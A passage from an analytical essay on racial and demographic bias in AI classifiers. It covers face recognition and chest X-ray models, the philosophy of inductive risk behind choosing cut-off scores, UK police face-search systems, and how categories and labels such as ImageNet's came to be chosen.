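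This shows that the best machines can be far more accurate than ordinary people, but it provides very little evidence about whether machines or people make errors more evenly across races. The researchers chose pairs that were equally difficult for Black and white viewers, so the test could hardly reveal an other-race effect in people. Of the 105 participants, 37 had also supplied the answers used to pick the hardest pairs, which makes people look slightly worse than they are. Only five pairs per race showed different people, too few to detect a false match rate of even 1 in 50.

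The result also depends on the program tested. On the same 20 pairs, an open-source network scored 1.00 on white faces and 0.72 on Black faces. A police force that assumed all such programs were now perfect could therefore choose one that performs much worse on Black faces.

Lay people may be the wrong comparison if the alternative to a machine is a professional. In a 2018 study, NIST tested 87 trained face examiners and found that the best algorithms performed as well as they did. However, 18 of the 20 face pairs showed white people and the other two showed East Asians, so the study barely tested racial differences.

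Later evidence suggests that training doesn't remove the problem. Yates, Cavazos and Jeckeln (2024), in *Perceptual Expertise of Forensic Examiners and Reviewers*, found that examiners did better than untrained people on faces of their own race but only about as well on faces of another race. The examiners couldn't use their normal casework methods, which might have helped. Jeckeln and O'Toole (2025), in *Constructing the Cross-race Triad Identity Matching (CRTIM) test*, reported that there was no public test of how well individuals identify faces of their own and other races, so an employer would have had trouble checking its own staff.

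People may still have an advantage with poor images. A researcher named Dunn told the magazine Nautilus that "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, are more accurate than AI at finding someone in low-resolution footage of a crowd. Machines' racial gaps also tend to be wider on such images. Cavazos and colleagues found more generally that the gaps in four algorithms grew as comparisons got harder.

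### Missed diagnoses in chest X-rays

Medicine provides a comparison with highly trained people on their own job. The most important error here is usually a miss, which sends an ill patient home untreated. A system can miss fewer patients overall and still have a larger gap between groups. Take 1,000 ill patients in each of two groups, and these invented results:

| | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Total missed | Gap |
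|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 200 | 200 | 400 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 100 |
| Model 2 | 20 | 260 | 280 | 240 |

Both models are more accurate than the radiologists, but both have a larger gap between the groups. Model 1 is better for both groups, so a hospital that rejected it for the sake of equality would harm the group B patients it wanted to protect. Model 2 is worse than the radiologists for group B, although it misses far fewer cases in total. Neither the total nor the gap is enough to show this difference between the models, so a comparison needs the miss rate for each group.

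*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and the doctors' reports attached to them, with three radiologists who read the same 666 X-rays. For three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better. But for all three, its miss rates differed more by sex, age and race than theirs did, and its gap between white men and Black women was especially large. A second model gave similar results.

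One possible reason is that the model can detect things in an X-ray that doctors can't. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of 480 X-rays and could distinguish Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.78. Three experienced radiologists did barely better than guessing at identifying patients' race. The model may therefore use race as a shortcut to a diagnosis, although the experiment doesn't prove this. The results do undermine the argument that a model must be colour-blind if it isn't given a patient's race.

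The comparison with radiologists is based on a small sample. The 666 images came from a collection in which about 5% of images are of Black patients. If the test set is similar, it contains about 36 images of Black patients, and fewer with any particular condition. Yang and colleagues also averaged the three radiologists' assessments, which could hide biases that differ between them. The study gives good reason to doubt that an accurate model will automatically be more even-handed than doctors, but it can't establish how radiologists in general compare with such models.

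### Shared and separate mistakes

Average error rates don't show who makes the mistakes. In the 2018 test of face examiners, individual accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 100%, according to UNSW (2018), an Australian university involved in the study. If one border officer misjudges a traveller's face, another may judge it correctly.

This variety can be useful. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged a machine's scores for 84 pairs of faces with the ratings of each of 73 people, from students to professional face examiners. The machine alone had an AUC of 0.947, and the person-machine pairs had a mean AUC of 0.962. But about a quarter of these pairs did worse than the machine alone, because the person was too inaccurate. When the researchers used the average only if the person's AUC was within 0.092 of the machine's,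 and otherwise used the machine's scores alone, the mean rose to 0.969.

A person who is less accurate than the machine can still improve its results, as long as the gap is small and the two make different mistakes. The researchers fitted the exact limit to the same data, and it was 0.188 in a second test, so it is not a general rule. They didn't report results by the race of the face, so it isn't clear whether such partnerships reduce racial gaps. The machine was also old, and fewer people are likely to be accurate enough to help a current system.

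Combining two copies of the same program brings no such benefit, because they give the same score to the same two photographs. Suppose a customer visits all five shops in a town, and each shop compares her with a list of known thieves. In one town, five guards do this by eye, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking an innocent customer for a thief. In another town, all five shops use the same program with the same cut-off and similar photographs, and the program mistakes 10% of innocent customers for thieves.

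| | Five independent guards | One program in five shops |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false accusations per customer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Customers accused at least once | 41% | 10% |
| Customers accused in all five shops | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |

The average error rate is the same, and the program accuses fewer customers. But its accusations all fall on the same one customer in ten, who can't escape them by shopping elsewhere. If the program also mistakes one stranger for another more often in one racial group, that group will make up a disproportionate share of these customers. Disagreement among the guards would at least show that something was wrong, whereas five identical answers can look like confirmation. Once somebody noticed the error, the supplier could correct it in every shop with a single update.

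Shops use different cameras and cut-offs, so identical software won't always repeat an error. But products that look different may share a component. Developers often build medical classifiers on a "foundation model", a large network that someone else has already trained. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022) tested three classifiers built on one such network. All three were 10.7% to 11.6% worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients than they were on average across groups. A model built without the shared network had smaller racial gaps.

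Switching to a different network may not help much either. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine different networks. In one hospital, 107 of them had statistically significant racial differences in false positives. The median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the condition. In a second hospital, 54 had significant differences, and the median difference across all the classifiers was 6. The classifiers shared training data and test patients, so their results are not independent, but products on the market may share training data too.

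People's mistakes aren't fully independent either, so the table above makes the guards look better than they are. If all five guards are white and the customer is Black, the other-race effect makes each of them more likely to misjudge her face, and someone who looks like a known thief to one guard will probably look like him to others. Guards of several races would probably share fewer mistakes, but five copies of one program would still give the same answer.

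## Choosing the cut-off score

Many of the error rates in the last two sections depend on a cut-off that somebody had to choose. The right choice depends on how bad a false positive is compared with a miss, so it is a case of inductive risk. The philosophical debate about inductive risk was originally about scientists.

### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, wanted a better argument against the value-free ideal than that scientists choose their problems for ethical reasons or have human prejudices, since the ideal allows the first and only asks them to resist the second. His own argument concerns a step that he thought no scientist could skip:

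1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

His examples come from quality control. We should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He thought the same choice arises whenever a statistician picks a significance level, such as the common 5%, and he quoted a textbook's admission that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

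Rudner left it to psychology and sociology to find out whether scientists consciously weigh the consequences of a mistake. A researcher who uses a 5% threshold because everyone else does may never think about those consequences, but she has still accepted a particular balance between two kinds of error.

### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor might want to give the vaccine to children, and a vet might want to give it to pet monkeys.

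Both can use the same rule, which is to choose the action with the best expected result. Let p be the probability that the batch is safe, H the harm of using a contaminated batch, and W the harm of throwing away a safe one. Using the batch has an expected harm of (1 − p)H, and throwing it away has an expected harm of pW. So it is better to use the batch when

pW > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H/(H + W).

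Suppose that using a contaminated batch of vaccine is 99 times as bad as wasting a safe one if the patients are monkeys, and 9,999 times as bad if they are children. The vet's cut-off for the probability that the batch is safe is then 0.99, and the doctor's is 0.9999. If the probability is 0.999, the vet should use the batch and the doctor shouldn't, so a scientist who simply "accepts" or "rejects" it will give one of them bad advice. Applying the doctor's cut-off to everyone would make the vet throw away vaccine he should use.

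Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of p has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties, one of which is that it doesn't resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability.

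Jeffrey seems right that the doctor and the vet are better placed than the scientist to weigh the errors. But Rudner's answer has some practical force, because the scientist eventually has to stop testing and write down a number, and whether another week of tests is worthwhile depends on what people will do with the vaccine. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was faulty, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

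### Whether a score avoids the problem

Much like Jeffrey's scientist, a company whose software outputs only scores can say that it leaves the value judgement to its customers. This may be a good division of labour, but it doesn't make the whole system value-free, because the customer still has to choose a cut-off. Using no cut-off is also a choice, since every search for somebody who isn't in the database then returns the wrong people.

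The company also differs from Jeffrey's scientist because his rule needs a probability, and a similarity score usually isn't one. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of a match. The real chance depends on the quality of the photograph, the size of the database and, with many programs, the person's race. The police therefore can't work out a sensible cut-off from the score alone. Somebody has to measure how often the system is wrong at each cut-off, and for whom.

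### The Police National Database

British police forces share a database of about 19 million photographs of people they have detained. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 face searches a month. Officers submit an image of an unknown person, often from a security camera, phone or doorbell, and a program made by Cognitec looks for similar faces.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of Cognitec's program with the same 401 volunteers and roughly 180,000 custody photographs as in its test of Idemia's program. When the person was in the database and there was no cut-off, Cognitec's program ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. In another 3,914 searches, the person was not in the database, so any match was wrong, and the results depended heavily on the cut-off.

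At a cut-off of 0.8, the program returned a false positive in 0.04% of these searches for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. At 0.9 there were no false positives at all. But at 0.9 the program found only 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the White ones and 87% of the Black ones. In 10,000 searches for members of each group, these rates would produce the following numbers:

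| | Cut-off 0.8 | Cut-off 0.85 | Cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives, person not in the database** | | | |
| White | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Asian | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| Black | 550 | 60 | 0 |
| Black women only | 990 | 120 | 0 |
| **Misses, person in the database** | | | |
| White | 130 | 310 | 870 |
| Asian | 60 | 80 | 210 |
| Black | 80 | 320 | 1,310 |
| Black women only | 60 | 200 | 990 |

The ratios between groups are less certain than they look. The standard error of the White rate at 0.8 is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that only one White volunteer had any false matches. A second such volunteer could have doubled the rate. But a difference as large as that between 4 and 550 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

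A false positive harms the person whose stored photograph the program returns, who may become a suspect, rather than the unidentified person in the submitted image. Most of the people the program returns belong to the same demographic group as the person in the image. A search for an unknown Black woman will therefore mostly put at risk other Black women who had nothing to do with the case.

How many people in each group are affected also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated what would happen at a cut-off of 0.7 if searches matched the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. By its arrest figures, Black women would be the subject of about 1% of searches, but they would make up 9% of the people wrongly ranked first. White men would be the subject of about 69% of searches and make up 29% of those people. (The test database had equal numbers from each group, so the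 shares in the national database would be different.)

Choosing a cut-off also means weighing the interests of different groups against each other. Suppose that for each group, the police run 10,000 searches for people in the database and 10,000 for people who aren't. Raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 has these effects:

| | False positives avoided | Extra misses | Extra misses per false positive avoided |
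|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 400 | 150 | 0.4 |
| Black | 550 | 1,230 | 2.2 |
| White | 4 | 740 | 185 |

Someone who thinks that a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss should want a cut-off of 0.9 for Asian and Black people but 0.8 for White people. Any single cut-off would be wrong by that standard for at least one group. Separate cut-offs would mean treating people differently because of their race, which many people would find worse.

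On these photographs, a cut-off of 0.85 looks like a good compromise, because it removes about nine tenths of the false positives for Black people and leaves Black and White people with nearly the same number of misses. But the police can't simply adopt it, because their database is about a hundred times as large as the test database and the images they search with are often much worse.

### The reversed cut-off

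The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and that the council ordered a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained, and the council reversed the change the following month.

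At 25,000 searches a month, the higher cut-off reduces the number of searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. According to the council's documents, it significantly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a previously effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit".

These numbers include every search with a possible match, right or wrong, so they don't measure how many criminals the police missed. In the laboratory's test, raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If something similar happened in real searches, most of the possible matches that disappeared were false, and the police lost much less than they thought. But correct matches from poor images may also score low, in which case the higher cut-off hid many culprits. The police could have found out by checking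 a sample of the lost matches against cases they had already solved.

The police and the Home Office also rely on human checks. A trained operator and an investigating officer must look at every possible match, and the police are supposed to find other evidence before they act. Wilding and Boffey report that, by November 2025, forces had not told the council of any wrongful arrests from these searches. But nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match. A year later, police inspectors found that the program was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

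Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that false matches waste police time. The campaign group Liberty (2025) called it deeply troubling that police kept using a system they knew was biased. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, only heard about the bias in late November 2025, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls the delay disappointing.

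It's reasonable for the police to care a lot about misses, since a missed match can leave a violent man free to attack someone else. The problem is more with how they made the decision. The forces that complained had to deal with the misses, but the people who were wrongly matched had no say and mostly didn't know there was a cut-off.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off was in use, but the Home Office says that at the setting police use, the program finds over 99% of the people who are in the database. In the laboratory's results, the program found that many only at a cut-off of about 0.8 or lower, where it returned a false positive in at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who weren't in the database. If the police use a cut-off in that range, the Home Office's statement that some groups are at higher risk "in a limited set of circumstances"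 seems too mild.

The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups. Better software makes the value judgement less important. If a wide range of cut-offs gives no errors, as with Idemia's program, people with very different views about false positives and misses can agree on a cut-off. They would still have to choose between the two kinds of error if the images were bad enough.

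### Essex Police

Essex Police use live face recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software, made by Corsight, gives scores up to 100. The force's *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) explains that tests with police officers found no false positives at a cut-off of 45, but that the force chose 55 to be more careful. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that an earlier assessment promised a setting of at least 0.6, a figure that came from tests of another company's software. Scores from different programs aren't comparable, so that figure was no basis for setting Corsight's cut-off.

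Two studies then tested the system at 55. In the first, researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Chelmsford in early 2025. The system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist. Its recognition rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for White people, a statistically significant difference. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used videos of its 401 volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. The system recognised 89% of them, with rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for White men. The laboratory said the differences between groups were not significant.

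The difference runs in the same direction in all the studies, and the conflicting results on significance may not mean much. The laboratory tested all six combinations of ethnicity and sex at once, which can hide a difference between two of them. Its published figures give a gap of 7.8 percentage points between Black and White men, with a standard error of about 2.5 points (√(1.4² + 2.1²)). That gap would be significant if tested alone, and narrowly significant after a standard correction for the 15 possible pairs of groups. But more Black volunteers took part on the day when the system worked best, so some of the gap probably comes from that day's conditions.

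Rudner's point about significance levels applies to the laboratory's standard, which counts a system as equitable if the test finds no significant difference at the 5% level. This lowers the risk of finding bias where there is none but makes real bias easier to miss, especially in a small test. At a cut-off score of 55, only three volunteers triggered any false alerts, so the test could hardly have shown whether false alerts were more common in one group. In the Cambridge study, four of the six people whom the system misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, quote the researchers' view that this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone".

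A system can disadvantage Black people by recognising them better than White people. If the police catch a larger share of the Black people on their watchlist than of the White people, Black offenders are more likely than White offenders to be arrested for the same crimes. Watchlists can also include missing people who are at risk, and among them the group that the system misses more often is worse off.

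After three false alerts in nine days, Essex Police stopped using the cameras in August 2025 while they looked into the Cambridge results. None of the cut-offs under discussion would have prevented all three alerts. One alert, which involved a photograph of a missing child in profile, had a score of 75, far above any of them.

The force then asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, about other cut-offs. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* summarises his advice:

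- Below 50: only if there is an exceptional need to identify as many people as possible. At 50 and below, the laboratory had found significant differences in false alerts between groups.
- 51: possible, but a gain of 1.7% in identifications is "not necessarily worth" a rise of 0.23% in false alarms.
- Above 55: not supported, because the police might miss offenders who are a threat to the public.

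This is the kind of case Steele has in mind. The two percentages are scientific findings, but whether one is worth the other is a value judgement, and a scientific adviser offered a view on it.

The percentages are also hard to compare directly, because the 0.23% fits the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000 photographs and Essex's watchlists have about 2,000. Essex's own counts are a better guide. In 76 deployments at 55, the cameras scanned about 2.6 million faces and produced 350 correct alerts and 4 false ones. In the laboratory's results, lowering the cut-off from 55 to 51 multiplies correct alerts by about 1.02 and false alerts by about 2.4. At those rates, Essex would have had roughly 7 more correct alerts and 5 more false ones. People will disagree about whether finding seven wanted or missing people justifies stopping five innocent passers-by for a few minutes. If the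 Cambridge figure of 50.7% is closer to the truth on Essex's streets, a lower cut-off might find many more than seven. The Cambridge researchers thought the force could safely lower the cut-off.

Essex kept the cut-off at 55 and started using the cameras again. The laboratory's results suggest that the length of the watchlist matters as much as the cut-off. At a cut-off of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expected false alerts for about 1 in 375 Black women, which is worse than the national guideline of 1 in 1,000. With a watchlist of 1,800, it expected about 1 in 3,700 and considered the same cut-off equitable.

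An officer who compares faces by eye also has to decide how similar two faces must be to count as a match, but she probably couldn't say what her standard is. Rudner thought that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgements. A numerical cut-off makes this easier, provided the people who set it publish the number and their reasons. Essex has done so, but British law hasn't required it. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* notes that official guidance told forces to set the cut-off "with care", but no law specified what it should be. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police face recognition.

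## Choosing the categories people are sorted into

A well-chosen cut-off can reduce a classifier's errors, but it can't add new categories. The bank's system, for example, has no category for a borrower who would repay if she had another three months, because nobody included one. So even a classifier that never picked the wrong category would reflect its makers' view of which differences between people matter.

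### Religion in the library

Librarians faced this problem long before computers. The Dewey decimal classification, a numbering scheme for library books that first appeared in 1876, reserves 200 to 299 for religion. A presentation by OCLC (2024), which owns the scheme, shows that seven of the ten divisions covered the Bible and Christianity in the original list and still do today. Other religions share the last ten numbers, which were labelled "Non-christian Religions" in 1876 and are now labelled "Other religions". Humphreys (2025), in *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*, counts roughly 65 sections out of 100 for Christianity and one for Islam, although Christianity has about 2.3 billion followers and Islam about 2 billion. An audit that only counted misfiled books would miss this imbalance, because a cataloguer who files a Quran under 297 is applying the scheme correctly.

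The Dewey Decimal scheme for religion suited the library where it began, which had a strong focus on Christianity. Elsewhere it is awkward, partly because crowded subjects get long numbers, such as 299.514 for *Taoism for Dummies*. OCLC's *200 Religion Class* describes an optional arrangement by region and period, intended to reduce the Christian bias. It moves that book to 221.1 and gives Islam 281 to 298. In Lawrence, Kansas, five library employees switched about 2,500 items to the new numbers in a week. But OCLC lists inertia first among the reasons the standard arrangement has lasted.

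Bowker and Star (1999) write in *Sorting Things Out* that an ideal classification sorts by consistent principles, has categories that don't overlap, and has a place for everything. They had never found a working system that did all three, and doubted that one could exist. So someone has to decide which cases to squeeze in and which differences to ignore. "Each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another", they write. They think this is inescapable and not bad in itself, but still an ethical choice. For example, by 1930 the official list of causes of death counted starvation as a misfortune if the victim was an adult and as homicide if the victim was a child. The homicide label blames someone for the death as well as recording that it was caused by lack of food.

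### Where ImageNet's categories came from

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, which researchers at Princeton and Stanford presented in 2009 and later expanded. It became one of the most influential training sets in computer vision. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), written by members of the ImageNet team, explains how the collection came to include thousands of categories of people.

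ImageNet's makers took their list of things to recognise from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. WordNet's compilers wanted to map the language, so the database includes many insults. ImageNet's makers left out nouns whose definitions marked them as offensive, but they missed many other offensive ones. They ended up with 21,841 categories, including 2,832 kinds of people.

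For each noun, a program then downloaded photographs from image search engines. Only about one in ten matched the noun, so the team hired more than 50,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check over 160 million candidates. Each worker saw a noun, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that matched. For a noun such as "philanthropist", workers looked for matching pictures, but the team didn't ask them whether a photograph can show that someone is a philanthropist.

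The team required more workers to agree when a noun was hard to judge, but with so many candidates this wasn't enough. Suppose a picture is added to a category only if five workers all accept it, and each has a 30% chance of accepting a random well-dressed man as a philanthropist. All five will accept him 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), so 10,000 such candidates would still add about 24 photographs to the category.

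Photographs found through search engines aren't a random sample, because the engines return the most distinctive pictures and the workers who label them agree on those most easily. For example, the category "Bahamian" consisted mainly of pictures of people in traditional costumes, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

### ImageNet Roulette

Crawford and Paglen's 2019 essay *Excavating AI* describes the labels in the person categories. A young man drinking beer was labelled an "alcoholic", a child in sunglasses a "failure, loser", and a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat a "snob". The labels included many racist and misogynistic slurs. The hierarchy also placed a dated word for intersex people under "bisexual", which was itself under "sensualist".

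Crawford, an AI researcher, and Paglen, an artist, also trained a classifier on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Users uploaded a photograph, and the program found the face and attached a label. Ruiz (2019) reports in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* that an editor at The Verge was labelled a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant", while people of colour got racist slurs. One Black user complained that the program only ever gave him words for his race, although "doctor" and "parent" were also on the list.

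Paglen calls the project a provocation in *ImageNet Roulette*. It wasn't a measurement, because people share the most shocking results and the artists had deliberately used the part of ImageNet that most researchers ignored. Even a more careful test couldn't have produced an error rate for "loser", because there is no right answer to compare the program's answers with.

### The ImageNet team's review

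The team had started its own review a year before Roulette went viral. In a September 2019 post, Yang and colleagues say they had disabled downloads of the full collection that January. Twelve graduate students had reviewed all 2,832 person categories and flagged 1,593 as unsafe. Of these, 438 were offensive in any context and 1,155 were "sensitive", meaning they could offend if applied inappropriately, as with labels for religion or sexual orientation. The team announced that it would remove all 1,593, along with 600,040 photographs. Crawford and Paglen welcomed this as a first step and took Roulette offline.

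Next, online workers rated the remaining 1,239 categories from 1 to 5 for how easily each word brings a picture to mind. Only 158 averaged 4 or more. By the team's standards, about 6% of the original person categories were both inoffensive and easy to picture.

Even this may be generous, since people can easily picture some words that don't describe anything visible in a photograph. "Daughter" got a perfect 5. Yang and colleagues suggest that workers who have daughters find them easy to picture, but nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman.

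The team also trained a neural network on 143 of the inoffensive categories. It was right 63.8% of the time for the categories that workers found easy to picture and 53.0% for the others. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, so the network did far better than chance even on categories that supposedly can't be seen. For one of these, "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, it got 89% of the pictures right because many of them showed ancient artefacts with distinctive colours.

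This is probably the review's most important result for anyone who trusts a classifier because it is accurate. High accuracy can mean that a category is visible, or just that the photographs under one label happen to look alike. A network could learn to recognise "philanthropists" by their dinner jackets and score well on test photographs from the same search engines.

### What the clean-up left

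ImageNet (2021) announced that about 2,700 of the person categories were no longer in the updated collection. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, examined the remaining images and found that 25,593 from deleted categories were still there under another label. The category "rapper" contained only Black men, and "legal representative" contained only men in business suits. The categories "friend" and "stranger" also remained, although almost everyone is a friend to some people and a stranger to others.

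Few developers seem to have used the cleaned version. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 image models in a popular software library, all trained on some version of the full ImageNet. Twenty came out after the clean-up, but only one used the cleaned data. Another 24 used the official version from 2011, and 38 used versions that Google or Microsoft had made for themselves.

However, when researchers say "ImageNet" they usually mean the subset of 1,000 categories used in the annual recognition contest. Only three of those categories are of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so a model trained on this subset never saw the label "loser". Developers who start from a model trained on the full collection often replace its categories with their own. Luccioni argues in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* that the biases still carry over into the new task. That is plausible, but she doesn't measure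 the size of the effect.

### Whether any label for a person is neutral

"Loser" is a bad label for a photograph for two reasons. It expresses a judgement of the person as well as describing them, like the thick concepts that Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li discuss, and a photograph can't show whether it applies. "Debtor" has only the second problem, since owing money is a plain fact but not a visible one. "Criminal" has both, because it can mean someone a court has convicted or someone who deserves contempt, and a portrait shows neither. When a vision model labels Black and Latino men as criminals more often than others, more training data can't teach it the right answer, because a picture doesn't show whether someone is a criminal.

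These objections rule out many categories but leave plenty of others. Crawford and Paglen go further, arguing that no one can build training data from a "neutral" or "apolitical" position, so deleting offensive words or balancing the photographs can't solve the problem.

It isn't entirely clear what would follow from this. Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, finds five arguments in Crawford's later book *Atlas of AI* (2021). Three of them imply that the problem can be solved, at least in principle. Developers could revise the categories, societies could get rid of the prejudices behind them, or developers could stop treating people like objects, perhaps by not classifying them at all. The other two imply that it can't be solved, either because every classification is an exercise of power or because turning people into data always strips away their context. Brown thinks Crawford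 mostly favours the argument about power but doesn't quite settle on it.

That argument seems correct about who chooses the categories, but it proves less than it appears to. Somebody decided that ImageNet should include scuba divers and apples, and could have decided otherwise. A realist, who thinks that some categories track facts no matter who chose them, can reply that choosing a category doesn't determine who belongs in it. Whether a person is swimming underwater with an air tank doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Sometimes a system's purpose also determines which categories it needs. The ImageNet team gives the example of identifying swimmers to keep them safe, and a system built for that has an obvious reason to distinguish swimmers from people on the beach.

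Even "scuba diver" is a little ambiguous, since a diver is still a diver when she is not diving. The team noticed the same problem with beekeepers, who appear in ImageNet mostly with bees. It wondered whether "basketball player" should be replaced with something like "person interacting with a basketball", which describes only what the person is doing.

A person's age is also a fact, fixed by their date of birth, but the label in a training set is often only a guess. For its *Diversity in Faces* collection, IBM had three online workers estimate each person's age. Age bands are also conventions. The ImageNet team divided adults at 40 and 65, based on American discrimination law. Developers elsewhere might divide them at 30 and 60 without disagreeing about anyone's age.

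Gender is harder to classify because a photograph shows hair, clothes and the shape of a face, and guesses based on these are usually right but sometimes wrong. UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 labelled faces, allows only 0 for male and 1 for female, so a classifier trained on it will be wrong about anyone who is neither. The ImageNet team labelled perceived gender instead and added the option "unsure". This is more defensible, because viewers can report how someone looks to them. But a customer who buys the classifier may still take its answer as a fact about the person.

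There is a fact about what a person feels, but their face is a poor guide to it. JAFFE, a set of photographs often used to train emotion classifiers, shows ten Japanese women posing seven expressions, including anger, fear and "neutral". A classifier that reproduced every label would have learned what these women do when asked to look angry. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that angry people scowl only about 30% of the time, and that people also scowl when they aren't angry.

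Race is the hardest case for the realist, because no measurement could show which of the following schemes is right. UTKFace sorts people into White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others". Apartheid South Africa had four categories and assigned people to them by "appearance and general acceptance or repute", and officials reclassified some people several times. Under the American "one-drop" rule, a single African ancestor made a person Black. According to Crawford and Paglen, that rule would have covered nearly all white South Africans.

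But race labels can still record how people in a particular society classify someone, which often affects how the police and employers treat that person. Bowker and Star describe how multiracial Americans marched on Washington in the 1990s for the right to choose more than one race on official forms. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the change because they feared it would blur distinctions that mattered for policy. Refusing to classify people by race or gender at all would also make some disparities impossible to measure. Gender Shades could reveal the high error rates for darker-skinned women only because it labelled every face by skin type and as male or female.

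Someone always chooses the categories, so in that sense no labelling of people is neutral. But it is false, or at least misleading, to say that every label is equally a matter of opinion, because calling someone a "scuba diver" is much closer to calling something an "apple" than to calling someone a "loser".

### Who the annotators are

Once developers have settled on a list, different people may still apply it differently. ImageNet's workers rated "peasant" 3.36 for how easy it is to picture, but gave "cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, only 1.70, presumably because few of them knew the word. A panel of Highland historians might have kept "cotter" and removed a different category. The twelve graduate students who decided what was offensive came from four countries but were all in one department.

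The effect of annotators' views is clearest for text. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) had 641 people rate how toxic 15 online posts were. Conservative participants, and those who agreed more with racist statements, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to give that rating to posts in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. Everyone rated the same posts, so a filter trained on these ratings would differ depending on who gave them.

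Labelling by majority vote can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 30% of one group and 80% of another find a certain joke offensive. If a company hires 80 annotators from the first group and 20 from the second, 40 of the 100 will call the joke offensive (24 + 16), so it will be labelled "not offensive". If the company hires 20 from the first group and 80 from the second, 70 will call it offensive (6 + 64), and the label will be "offensive". A classifier could reproduce the majority labels perfectly in either case.

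### Withdrawn labels

Some companies have dropped certain categories. In 2020 Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in its image-labelling service for developers, on the grounds that appearance doesn't reveal gender. The service still rated faces for joy, sorrow, anger and surprise.

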